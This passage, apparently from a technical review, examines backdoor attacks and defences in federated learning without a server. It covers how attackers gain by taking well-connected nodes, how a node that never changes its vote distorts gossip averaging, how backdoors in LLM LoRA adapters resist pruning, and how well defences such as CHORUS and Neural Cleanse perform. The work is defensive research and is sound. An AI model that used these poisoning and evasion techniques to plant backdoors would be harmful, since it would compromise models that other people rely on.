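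The equation is less useful for predicting the attack success rate. As Pan and Tang increased the size of the malicious updates, the success rate rose smoothly in the language model but abruptly in the traffic-sign network. A backdoor at a contamination level of 0.5 could therefore work rarely or nearly always.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, measured the spread by training 16 nodes on CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, one attacker and no defence. The attacker's direct neighbours picked up the backdoor first and reached an average attack success rate above 80%. The other nodes picked it up later and reached about 60%.

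The attack could succeed even when honest nodes rejected most of the malicious updates. The average attack success rate was 55% when they rejected half of them and 34% when they rejected three quarters.

In another run, the attacker stopped spreading the backdoor at round 100 and started again at round 180. During those 80 rounds, the average attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points, and it rose quickly once the attacker resumed. If the rate fell from roughly 60% to 30% and is a fair measure of contamination, the loss was about 1% per round. The second assumption is doubtful, since a backdoor can weaken considerably before it stops working. Still, the result suggests that the 10% in the example above, and the 30% that Pan and Tang used, may be too optimistic.

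### Where the attackers are

The position of malicious nodes in the network matters when federated learning has no server. With a server, it makes no difference to the average which clients are malicious, provided the clients hold similar data. Syros, Yar and colleagues studied the effect of position in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023), using 60 nodes, three of them malicious, that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

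Researchers compared attackers placed at random with attackers placed using four measures of a node's importance. These were its number of links, its PageRank (high for nodes linked to other well-connected nodes), its effective network size (high for nodes that bridge separate groups), and its clustering coefficient (the share of its neighbours that are linked to one another). When clean accuracy was in the low 90s, attackers placed using any of the first three measures were generally about twice as successful as those placed at random. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the attack worked very well from any position. A good position therefore mainly made the attack succeed sooner, which matters if the nodes stop training early.

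The attackers did not need to know how the whole network was connected. When they could choose nodes only from a connected region containing 20% of the network, the final attack success rate was 98%, compared with 99% when they could choose from all nodes. Uneven data across the nodes helped the attackers, because fewer honest nodes had enough correctly labelled images of each class to counteract the poisoned ones. The attack also remained highly successful in networks of 80 and 100 nodes.

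Syros and colleagues compared three kinds of network: random graphs, small-world graphs (in which nodes form tight groups but are only a few links apart) and scale-free graphs (in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few). Scale-free graphs were the most vulnerable, and they attribute this to attackers taking over the hubs. However, nodes in their scale-free graph also had more neighbours on average (19.2, compared with 12 in the small-world graph and 5.5 in the random one), so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of hubs from the effect of extra links.

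Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, largely avoid this problem by comparing six kinds of network with similar average numbers of links, between about four and five per node. Each network had 50 nodes, five of them malicious, and trained on MNIST for 30 rounds. To estimate how exposed the honest nodes $H$ are to a set of malicious nodes $B$ over $T$ rounds, they compute

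$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\,\mathbf{1}_H^\top\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}W^t\Big)\mathbf{1}_B$$

where $\mathbf{1}_H$ and $\mathbf{1}_B$ are lists with ones for the nodes in each set and zeros elsewhere. This adds up the influence that travels from malicious to honest nodes along all routes, much like Pan and Tang's series but without fading and with a fixed end. The table shows average attack success rates for random positions, for the nodes with the most links, and for nodes chosen to make $\Phi_T$ large.

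| Network | Random | Most links | Large $\Phi_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Core and periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Five communities, uneven links | 27.2% | 56.0% | 64.7% |
| Ring of small groups | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (densely linked groups) | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Random points linked by distance | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |

In the first three networks, some nodes (hubs) have far more links than others. These networks were the safest when the attackers' positions were random and the most vulnerable when the attackers held the hubs. Hubs therefore seem to protect a network unless attackers control them.

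The mixing proportions explain why. Gabrielli and Tolomei use a common rule that gives the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ a weight of $1/(1+\max(d_i,d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of links that node $i$ has. A hub with 15 links to less connected nodes has a weight of 1/16 in each of their models, or 15/16 in total. A node linked only to two such hubs has a total weight of 2/16. A malicious hub therefore has 7.5 times as much direct influence as a malicious node with two links, whose model makes up only 1/16 of each hub's mix.

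This may also explain an apparent contradiction in Pan and Tang's results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded less often in their scale-free networks than in networks where every node had the same number of links. With 30% of nodes malicious, the attack on the traffic-sign model succeeded 60% of the time in the scale-free network and 73% in the other. Pan and Tang appear to have placed the attackers at random, so most would have been on nodes with few links.

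Results for rings depend on which nodes the researchers measure. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring survived only some links beyond its source. Bouchiha and colleagues measured the worst-hit honest node and found a peak attack success rate of 98% on a ring and 65% on a large network with ten links per node. These findings can both be true because a node on a ring has only two neighbours, so a malicious neighbour supplies half of what the node receives.

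The attackers' position can also change how effective a defence appears. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, in which a node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. With 20 nodes, four of them malicious and placed as in the original evaluation of BALANCE, the average attack success rate was 39.2% on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. Moving the attackers to positions with a larger $\Phi_T$ raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%.

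### Pruning a node once

Suppose an honest node has one neighbour, an attacker whose contamination level is always 1. The node gives equal weight to its own model and the attacker's, then loses 10% of its contamination to honest training:

$$s(t+1) = 0.9\,\big(0.5\,s(t) + 0.5\big) = 0.45\,s(t) + 0.45$$

The node's backdoor level settles at 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Even if the node finds exactly the right neurons, sets their weights to zero and removes the backdoor completely, ordinary training and averaging then raise its level to 0.45 after one round, 0.65 after two and 0.74 after three, which is 91% of the old level.

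Faster fading lowers the level the node returns to, but does not slow its return. With a loss of 1% per round, the steady level is 0.98 and the node regains 88% of it in three rounds. With a loss of 30% per round, the steady level is only 0.54, but the node regains 96% of it, also in three rounds.

A node has a similar problem when the attacker gets much less than half of the weight and most of its neighbours are honest. Suppose every honest node has ten neighbours, one of them malicious, and gives half of the weight to its own model and 5% to each neighbour's. With a 10% loss per round, all the honest nodes settle at a level of 0.31. If one of them prunes its model and its honest neighbours stay at about 0.31, its level rises to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.28 over the next three rounds, and the last of these is again 91% of its old level. About three quarters of the contamination in the first of those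 rounds comes from honest neighbours, so cutting the link to the attacker would not be enough.

### Keeping the mask in place

In these examples, pruning is only temporary. The node sets some weights to zero, but its neighbours' models still have nonzero values for those weights, so averaging makes them nonzero again. To make pruning permanent, the node has to reapply its pruning mask after every round of training and mixing. The masked weights then stay at zero whatever the neighbours send, so a backdoor that needs them can't return to this node.

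But the attacker can train the backdoor into weights that the mask keeps. Suppose a backdoor can work through either of two neurons, P or Q, and the attacker has been using P. The node masks P permanently, and its contamination falls to zero. This protects the node only until the attacker retrains the backdoor to use Q. If everything else is as in the two-node example, the node's contamination then rises again to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.74.

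Nodes exchange whole models, so the zeros in an honest node's model also reveal its mask to every neighbour. An attacker can use the mask to avoid putting the backdoor in weights that the node prunes. The FixMask attack on Lockdown showed how well a backdoor can survive in the weights that honest participants keep, although that was in training with a server.

A permanent mask can also reduce accuracy more than a single round of pruning. After a single round, averaging and training can restore useful weights that the node removed by mistake, but a mask keeps them at zero. If the neighbours' models use a masked neuron to recognise trucks, their later layers depend on its output. The node keeps averaging in those layers, although its own masked neuron sends them no signal.

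A node can cap the influence of its neighbours' updates, as Syros and colleagues propose, without knowing which neurons carry the backdoor. It needs to know this to choose a mask, and it may have to choose again whenever the attacker changes tactics.

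## Does pruning scale to many decentralised nodes?

The claim that pruning does not scale to decentralised learning can mean that pruning fails as the number of nodes grows, as the models get larger, or whenever there is no coordinator. The last problem would affect small networks too, because even a decentralised network of five nodes has no coordinator.

Larger models do not seem to make pruning slow. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors were in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. Pruning took about 20 seconds on Llama-3-8B, compared with 49 seconds for fine-tuning. However, it barely affected the average attack success rate, which went from 77% to 80% on that model, from 74% to 75% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78% to 76% on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning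 and a third defence also left the rate above 70%, so these backdoors were hard to remove with any of the older methods. Damping carefully chosen neurons has worked on models of this size, as described earlier. As with small models, the difficulty is choosing the right parts to remove.

The more serious objection concerns the missing coordinator. When Bouchiha and colleagues chose defences for BackDFL, they left out methods that clean a finished model, citing Adversarial Neuron Pruning, because "their assumptions do not hold in DFL settings". They did not say which assumptions they meant, and they did not run an experiment to check. The argument can be spelled out as four claims:

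1. Pruning needs clean data that represent every class, and a node has only its own data.
2. The nodes have to agree on a mask, and nobody is there to count their votes.
3. Pruning cleans a finished model, while a node's neighbours keep sending poisoned ones.
4. The cost of pruning grows with the number of nodes.

### A node has only its own data

Adversarial Neuron Pruning works with about 500 clean images. If 20 nodes share the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, each has 2,500 on average. The average falls to 500 with 100 nodes and to 50 with 1,000. But it falls only because experimenters split one dataset among more nodes. A hospital that joins a real network brings its own data, so the other nodes don't end up with less.

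Missing classes are a bigger problem. A node without any pictures of trucks can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to trucks from one that responds only to the trigger, because neither activates on the node's images.

A node's own data can badly mislead it, as an experiment on a different defence shows. Biswas and colleagues developed ARGUS, in which each node searches the models it receives for a trigger that works on its own images. When the data were very uneven and nodes relied only on their own searches, they rejected 82% of the models they received. This fell to 14% when nodes first compared their triggers with those found by other nodes that had received the same model. ARGUS judges whole models instead of neurons, but a node that prunes alone would also risk mistaking ordinary differences in data for signs of a backdoor.

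Neighbours could help without sharing their data. At each stage of pruning, a node could ask them how accurate the model is on their images, as the server can ask its clients in Wu and colleagues' method. To estimate roughly how much this would help, suppose each node has images of three of the ten classes, chosen at random. The chance that a node and its three neighbours all lack a given class is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so on average they would lack 2.4 of the ten classes. With ten neighbours, the average would be 0.2.

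A well-connected node could therefore get accuracy figures for nearly every class, but malicious neighbours might lie. An attacker could say that removing the backdoor neurons ruins its accuracy on trucks, and a node without pictures of trucks couldn't check.

Some methods need little or no clean data. Wehbi and colleagues report that their method removes backdoors after training without access to clients' data or a large clean dataset. It uses information collected during training, but it was designed for federated learning with a server. Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs no images, so any node could run it, but it worked poorly on the one federated network Huang and colleagues tested it on.

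### Nobody counts the votes

In Lockdown, by Huang and colleagues, each client chooses which weights to train and records them in a mask. After the last round, the server compares the masks and deletes the weights that too few clients chose. ARGUS, by Biswas and colleagues, says that the clients' part could work without a server but the server's part could not, because comparing the masks needs a coordinator. Biswas and colleagues make this judgement in their review of earlier work and do not test it. They also describe the comparison as happening every round, but Lockdown does it only once, so nodes without a server would need to organise only one comparison.

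Nodes also may not all need the same mask. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes pruning methods in which each client makes a mask for its own model, and the clients then agree on one mask for everybody. By contrast, in the server-free training method of *DisPFL* (2022), each node keeps its own mask and adjusts it to its own data. A modified averaging step combines models that have different masks.

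DisPFL is designed to save communication, and one of its features could weaken a backdoor defence. When a node adds a weight back to its mask, it can take the value from its neighbours' average instead of starting at zero. This gives the weight a head start in training, but it may also restore part of the backdoor if the neighbours' models contain it.

Even if the nodes keep different masks, voting might still be useful, since it combines their information and limits the influence of a few dishonest nodes. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) shows that voting can work without a server. Its method, CHORUS, is for nodes that jointly train LoRA adapters for a language model. The attacker's backdoor makes the model refuse any request that contains a trigger word.

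When a node sends out its adapter, all its neighbours test it. Each neighbour writes prompts that include an example of a refusal, and scores the adapter by how often it copies the refusal. A backdoored adapter does this much more often than a clean one, even if the tester's trigger word is different from the attacker's. The neighbours then share their scores, and reject the adapter if more than half the scores are above 25%. CHORUS also has a second test, which checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal sentence.

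In the main experiments, with 16 nodes and one attacker, the two tests together caught every poisoned adapter in every round and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

A vote can therefore work without a server if the voters are the few nodes that received the same model. Voting on neurons would be harder, because a node can run an adapter and see that it refuses, but can't tell which neurons carry the backdoor unless it has the trigger.

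#### How often attackers would win a local vote

CHORUS assumes that most of every node's neighbours are honest. The following calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, estimates how often that would fail if attackers were placed at random. If each neighbour is malicious with probability $p$, the chance that attackers form a majority among $d$ neighbours is

$$\sum_{k>d/2}\binom{d}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{d-k}$$

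With $p=0.15$, the share of attackers in BackDFL, the chance that attackers are a majority of a node's three neighbours is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6%. With ten neighbours, a majority takes at least six attackers, and the chance is 0.14%. CHORUS's assumption also fails in a tie, and counting ties raises the chance of failure to about 1%.

These percentages stay the same as the network grows, but the number of affected neighbourhoods increases. In a network of 1,000 nodes, attackers would have a majority in about 61 neighbourhoods if each contained three nodes, or in one or two if each contained ten. A backdoor could spread from any of these to the rest of the network.

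More links can make up for this. The chance that at least half of a node's neighbours are malicious is no more than

$$\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^d$$

which is about $0.714^d$ when $p$ is 0.15. With 1,000 nodes, 35 neighbours each are enough to keep the expected number of such neighbourhoods below 0.01. With a million nodes, 55 are enough. A network a thousand times larger therefore needs only about 1.6 times as many links per node, so randomly placed attackers would not prevent local voting from scaling.

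But attackers may not be placed at random. Syros and colleagues found that attackers who controlled well-connected nodes were especially effective. Suppose 15% of the nodes are malicious, but they have so many links that they make up 40% of honest nodes' neighbours. Attackers then have a majority in 35% of neighbourhoods of three and 17% of neighbourhoods of ten.

An honest majority doesn't guarantee safety either. In BackDFL's default network, three of the 20 nodes are malicious and every node has ten neighbours, so attackers can never be a majority of a node's neighbours. The strongest attack still got past every defence on CIFAR-10. Those defences did not use CHORUS's kind of vote, but many compare the models a node receives, which should be easier when most come from honest nodes.

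### Counting votes by gossip

All the nodes in a network could also vote together without a server. They already average their models with their neighbours, and they could average their votes in the same way. This is called gossip averaging. For each neuron, a node starts with 1 if it wants to keep the neuron and 0 if it wants to prune it. In every round, it mixes its number with its neighbours' numbers:

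$$v(t+1)=W\,v(t)$$

Here $v(t)$ lists all the nodes' numbers for one neuron, and $W$ is the table of mixing proportions. If every row and column of $W$ adds up to 1, the sum of the nodes' numbers never changes. In a connected network with the mixing rule below, every node's number then approaches the share of votes to keep the neuron, which is the same share the server calculates in Wu and colleagues' method.

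How quickly the nodes agree depends on the shape of the network. Let $\lambda$ be the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value. When $W$ is symmetric, as it is here, each round shrinks the disagreement between nodes to at most $\lambda$ times its previous size. Reducing it to 1% therefore takes about $\ln(0.01)/\ln(\lambda)$ rounds. The table gives rough figures for nodes that put half the weight on their own number and split the rest equally among their neighbours.

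| Network | $\lambda$ | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 20 nodes | 0.976 | 186 |
| Ring of 1,000 nodes | 0.99999 | about 467,000 |
| Large random network, ten neighbours each | about 0.8 | about 21 |

Gossip is very slow on a ring of 1,000 nodes, but on a random network with ten links per node, the number of rounds it needs hardly depends on the number of nodes. Biswas and colleagues likewise find in their ARGUS paper that the speed of ordinary decentralised training depends on the eigenvalues of the mixing table and on how often nodes reject honest models.

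If nodes have different numbers of neighbours, the columns of $W$ may not add up to 1. Under the mixing rule above, a node's influence on the result is proportional to its number of links. The rule that Gabrielli and Tolomei use avoids this because it gives each link the same weight in both directions.

Cutting off suspected attackers can upset the balance again. In their CHORUS paper, Biswas and colleagues point out that one node may reject another's model while the other still accepts the first node's. The columns then no longer add up to 1. If nodes ignored suspicious votes in the same way, the final figure would no longer be a simple count.

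#### A node that never changes its vote

Gossip averaging works only if every node follows the protocol. An attacker can send 1 for the backdoor neuron in every round, whatever its neighbours send.

Suppose four nodes, A, B, C and D, form a ring. A is the attacker and always sends 1, while the honest nodes start at 0. The correct result is 0.25, so a majority wants to prune the neuron. The honest nodes' numbers change as follows:

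| Round | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 |

By round 6, every honest node calculates that most of the network voted to keep the neuron. One attacker has outvoted three honest nodes because averaging counts its vote again every round.

The same thing happens in a large network. Suppose 15% of the nodes are malicious and placed at random in a network with ten links per node. On average, an honest node gives 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5% of the weight to attackers. If every honest node starts at 0, their average after $t$ rounds is roughly $1-0.925^t$. This passes one half after nine rounds, although only 15% of the nodes voted to keep the neuron. If every node were honest, the count would take about 21 rounds to settle, so the nodes can't avoid the problem by stopping early.

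Nodes could avoid this by passing on signed ballots instead of averages. Each node would sign its votes with a cryptographic key, and its neighbours would forward them unchanged. Every node could then count each ballot once, so repeating a vote would have no effect. To reach every node, ballots would need as many rounds as there are links on the shortest path between the two most distant nodes. This is 500 rounds on a ring of 1,000 nodes, but only four or five on a typical random network of the same size with ten links per node.

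#### Fake identities

Signatures prevent an attacker from voting twice under one name, but not from using many names. If a network has 850 honest nodes and 150 malicious ones, the attackers need only 701 more identities to outnumber the honest nodes. One computer can run many identities, so they don't need a new computer for each.

A server can control who registers, but without one, any node that accepts a new neighbour may also be admitting a new voter. This need not be a problem for a dozen hospitals that know one another and can agree on a list of members. If anyone can join the network, though, it is a strong reason not to rely on votes, whether across the whole network or among neighbours.

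CHORUS avoids part of this problem by having nodes share evidence instead of conclusions. In its second test, nodes exchange the refusal sentences they have found, and each node tests all of them itself. A malicious node can add useless sentences to the list, but it can't change another node's result.

Sharing masks would not work as well. A node can check whether a proposed mask reduces its accuracy on clean images, but it can't check whether the mask removes a backdoor unless it knows the trigger.

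Sharing triggers could solve this. In ARGUS, neighbours already compare the triggers they have recovered from a model. Biswas and colleagues suggest that once neighbours have confirmed a trigger, a node could use it to remove the backdoor instead of discarding the whole model, but they leave this to future work. A node that has the trigger could measure how each neuron reacts to it, which most pruning scores can only estimate. ARGUS searches only for small patches, so this approach would not help with a trigger such as a green car.

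#### Votes that attackers can read

Votes that pass through the whole network also show attackers which parts of the model honest nodes want to keep. An attack that used this kind of information defeated Lockdown. Attackers receive this information as ordinary participants in a gossip network, whereas they would have to find another way to obtain it if a server collected the votes.

If the nodes vote during training, attackers can move the backdoor before the next vote. If the nodes vote once at the end of training, each can apply the result to its own model and ignore any later updates.

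### Neighbours keep sending poisoned models

In the simple models in the previous section, a node that pruned its model and continued training regained about 90% of its contamination within three rounds. This is a serious problem if the model has to stay clean during training, but much less of one if a clean model is only needed for use.

A node could keep two copies of its model. It would keep training one and exchanging it with its neighbours, and would prune the other to use for predictions. Since the node never averages the pruned copy with other models, its neighbours can't put the backdoor back. To update the pruned copy, the node can copy the training model again and prune the new copy.

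This would also keep the mask private, because the node sends out only the unpruned copy. Attackers could still guess the node's pruning method and design a backdoor to survive it, but they could not see the result and adjust the backdoor.

A node that keeps two copies is in much the same position as a customer who has downloaded a finished network. It has the same difficulty finding the backdoor, and it may also lack images of some classes. It has to prune every new version, each of which may be as contaminated as the last. Nodes that do not prune get no protection, because the backdoor keeps spreading through the training copies.

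### What pruning costs as the network grows

Each node prunes its own model, so the computing time per node does not depend on the number of nodes. The total work grows as nodes are added, but it is divided among them.

Pruning can require more communication without a server. With a server, client voting takes only one or two rounds of messages, but without one, every node might have to collect every other node's mask. The following estimate, which again does not come from any of these papers, uses ResNet-18, which has 4,810 neurons and about 11 million weights. A mask needs one bit for each neuron or weight.

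| What nodes collect | Masks over neurons | Masks over weights |
|---|---|---|
| One mask | 0.6 kB | 1.4 MB |
| 1,000 masks, collected by one node | 0.6 MB | 1.4 GB |
| 1,000 masks, collected by each of 1,000 nodes | 0.6 GB | 1.4 TB |

At 44 MB per model, a node with ten neighbours receives 440 MB in every training round. Sending it 1,000 masks over neurons would add a negligible amount of data. The same number of masks over weights would take about as much data as three rounds of training, which is practical for a single vote at the end but not for a vote every round.

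Gossip averaging avoids collecting all the masks, but each message has to contain fractions instead of single bits. At 32 bits per number, a message about neurons takes 19 kB, and a message about weights is as large as the model. A vote over weights on the random network above would therefore need about as much communication as 21 extra rounds of training.

Testing models may add more overhead than exchanging votes. CHORUS adds only 404 bytes to each update, while the adapters take up about 80 MB. But it makes training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, because nodes have to generate text with every adapter they test. Those nodes had only three neighbours each. A node with 35 neighbours, the number that would make local voting safe in the calculation above, might have to test 35 adapters per round. CHORUS reduces the work by testing expelled neighbours only occasionally.

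The load on each node therefore depends mainly on how many neighbours the node has and whether it votes on neurons or weights. The size of the whole network matters less, unless the network has a shape, such as a ring, that makes messages travel a long way.

### Experiments without a server

*Optimizing Model Pruning in Decentralized Learning Networks with DFL-Trim* (Pinto, Masci and colleagues, 2025) shows that nodes can prune together without a coordinator when their aim is compression. In DFL-Trim, all nodes start with the same trained model. Each node then trains on its own data, prunes its model and sends it to its neighbours. It averages the models it receives with its own and prunes the result. Each node calculates its own mask, without anyone collecting votes.

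Pinto and colleagues tested two image networks on CIFAR-10 with 12 nodes. They connected the nodes either in a ring or in a random network with 30% of the possible links, and pruned between 20% and 80% of each model. Accuracy was similar in both arrangements, but the random network needed more communication because it had more links. The amount of data each node sends depends on its number of neighbours, the number of rounds and the size of the model, but not on the total number of nodes. The delay grows with the distance between the two nodes that are furthest apart.

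How nodes chose what to prune made more difference. Accuracy held up best when they removed the least important individual weights from anywhere in the model. Removing a fixed share from every layer, or removing whole filters, generally did more damage. The conclusion calls the best method "Global Structured Pruning", but the paper says earlier that this was too resource-intensive to implement, so the conclusion presumably means global unstructured pruning.

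DFL-Trim shows that nodes can prune repeatedly and still end up with accurate models, but its experiment had no attackers. No node was missing any classes either, because all the nodes had the same images, which each node altered in its own way.

DFL-Trim would also have trouble keeping a backdoor out. Suppose a node on a ring has set a backdoor weight to zero, but the same weight is still 0.9 in both its neighbours. Averaging the three models brings the node's weight back up to (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. If the node prunes small weights, it will probably keep this one.

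No published experiment appears to use pruning to remove a backdoor from models trained without a server. The closest experiment is in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025), which removes a BadNets backdoor by unlearning, meaning further training to make the model forget particular data. It uses ten nodes, all linked to one another and holding similar data. One node has 1,000 poisoned images. The model passes from node to node for 100 steps of training, then 100 steps of unlearning, which aims to reduce the backdoor's success rate to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

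This setup is much easier than the one Bouchiha and colleagues had in mind. The nodes are told which data to forget, and every node has data from every class and can communicate directly with every other node. The experiment compares unlearning to fine-tuning and to two methods that add noise during training, but not to pruning.

A direct test would not be hard to set up, because Bouchiha and colleagues designed BackDFL so that other researchers can add defences without changing its main code. After training, each honest node could run Adversarial Neuron Pruning on a copy of its model, using only its own images. Repeating the test with IID data would show how much missing classes affect the result, and pruning a centrally trained model with the same images would show how much averaging affects it.

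## Pruning compared with other backdoor defences

Pruning repairs a network that already contains a backdoor. Most other defences try to keep the backdoor out by rejecting or weakening suspicious updates before a server or node averages them. Pruning can still work after such a filter misses an attacker and the backdoor gets in, but only if the defender can find the backdoor inside the network, usually without knowing the trigger.

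### Reconstructing the trigger

Some defences work out an approximate trigger from the network itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small patch can move any image into the attacker's target class, while moving every image into another class takes a much larger change.

A patch consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a stencil $s$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the patch to an image $x$ gives

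$$x' = (1-s)\odot x + s\odot\Delta$$

so the patch replaces a pixel where $s$ is 1 and leaves it alone where $s$ is 0. For each class $y$, the defender uses clean images to search for the smallest patch that works:

$$\min_{s,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}s_{i,j}$$

The first term pushes the images into class $y$, and the second keeps the patch small. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

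The defender then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. Let $M$ be the median patch size and $D$ the median distance from $M$. A class with a patch of size $S$ has an anomaly index of $|S-M|/(1.4826\,D)$. The defender flags a class as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. Suppose the patches for a network's five classes have sizes of 15, 90, 100, 105 and 120 pixels. Then $M$ is 100 and $D$ is 10, so the first class has an index of 85/14.8, or 5.7. No other class has an index above 1.4. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

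#### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

Neural Cleanse includes a pruning method. The defender runs images with and without the reconstructed trigger through the network, ranks the neurons by how much their activations differ, and removes those with the largest differences first. The defender can stop when the reconstructed trigger no longer works, whereas fine-pruning has to rely on clean accuracy to decide when to stop.

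In a traffic-sign network, removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero but lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough for the backdoor to work, but others could evidently replace them once they were removed. In a face-recognition network with only 160 neurons in that layer, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better. It removed at most 8% of the neurons and brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four BadNets networks, while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

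The method depends on reconstructing the trigger well. Wang and colleagues also tested two networks backdoored by the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed triggers were six to eleven times smaller than the real ones and appeared in a different part of the image. Pruning 30% of the neurons in one of these networks reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10%, but the real trigger still worked 87% of the time. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

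#### Unlearning

The alternative is to fine-tune the network to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a sample of the training data, usually a tenth, pasted the reconstructed trigger onto a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass. The table compares the real trigger's success rate after this fine-tuning with its rate after fine-tuning on clean images alone.

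| Network and attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces (1,283 people), BadNets | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces (65 people), BadNets | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a square | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

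Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points and rose in several networks. Unlearning takes more computing time than pruning but works better with an imperfect reconstruction. Iwahana and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning beat pruning when both used the same estimate of the trigger's effect.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) later got less favourable results for all three repairs in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*. They applied fine-pruning, clean fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse to the same backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, which they had trained with a server. The defender had 100 clean images. Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate to between 12% and 58%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Better settings or more data might help, since they tried only one configuration of each method and 100 images is a fifth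 of what Adversarial Neuron Pruning normally uses. However, a node with few images would face similar conditions.

Reconstruction can also be slow. Checking the network that recognised 1,283 people took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely classes early. If a backdoor affects only one source class, the defender may have to search every pair of source and target classes, which means 1,806 searches for a network with 43 classes instead of 43. In the traffic-sign network, detection failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor, because small patches were no longer unusual.

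### Filtering and clipping updates

Robust aggregation doesn't look for a trigger at all. It assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones and limits the effect of those that stand out. The trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, works on one weight at a time. Multi-Krum compares whole updates. If a server or node receives $n$ updates and expects $r$ of them to be malicious, it gives update $j$ the score

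$$s_j=\sum_{k\in A_j}\lVert\theta_k-\theta_j\rVert^2$$

where $A_j$ contains the $n-r-1$ updates closest to $j$. It rejects the $r$ updates with the highest scores and averages the others.

In an example with five clients, four honest updates would set a weight to 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the attacker's would set it to 1.50. With $r=1$, each client's score is the sum of the squared distances to the three nearest updates. The attacker scores 2.71 and no honest client scores above 0.08, so Multi-Krum rejects the attacker. If the attacker submits 0.65 instead, its score is only 0.035. The honest client at 0.40 then has the highest score, 0.073, so Multi-Krum rejects it and keeps the attacker.

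Clipping accepts every update but limits its length to a maximum $C$:

$$u\leftarrow u\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert_2}\Big)$$

Some defences add random noise after clipping to weaken any remaining backdoor. Clipping works well against attackers who scale up their updates, but is less effective against those who send small malicious updates over many rounds.

FLAME first groups updates that point in similar directions and discards those outside the largest group. It then clips the rest to the median length of the updates and adds only as much noise as it estimates is needed to remove what is left of the backdoor. This filtering requires honest updates to form a recognisable group, which is less likely when clients hold different data.

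Certified defences come with a proof that some attacks cannot change a network's answer. CRFL clips the global model and adds noise to it during training. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes their most common answer. In the simplest version of the argument, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the copies give the most common answer. No change to the weights with a total length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can then alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.9$, the limit is 0.0128. If the change is spread evenly over 11 million weights, each weight can move by about 0.000004. The guarantee therefore covers only backdoors of limited size. Biswas and colleagues class CRFL among the methods that need a server, because it works on the aggregated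 model.

### Results with a server

Dao and colleagues compared many of these defences in BackFed. Their CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Edge-case attacks use unusual images as triggers. A3FL and IBA keep adjusting the trigger to suit the current model.

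| Defence | Fixed patch | Patch split among attackers | Edge case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
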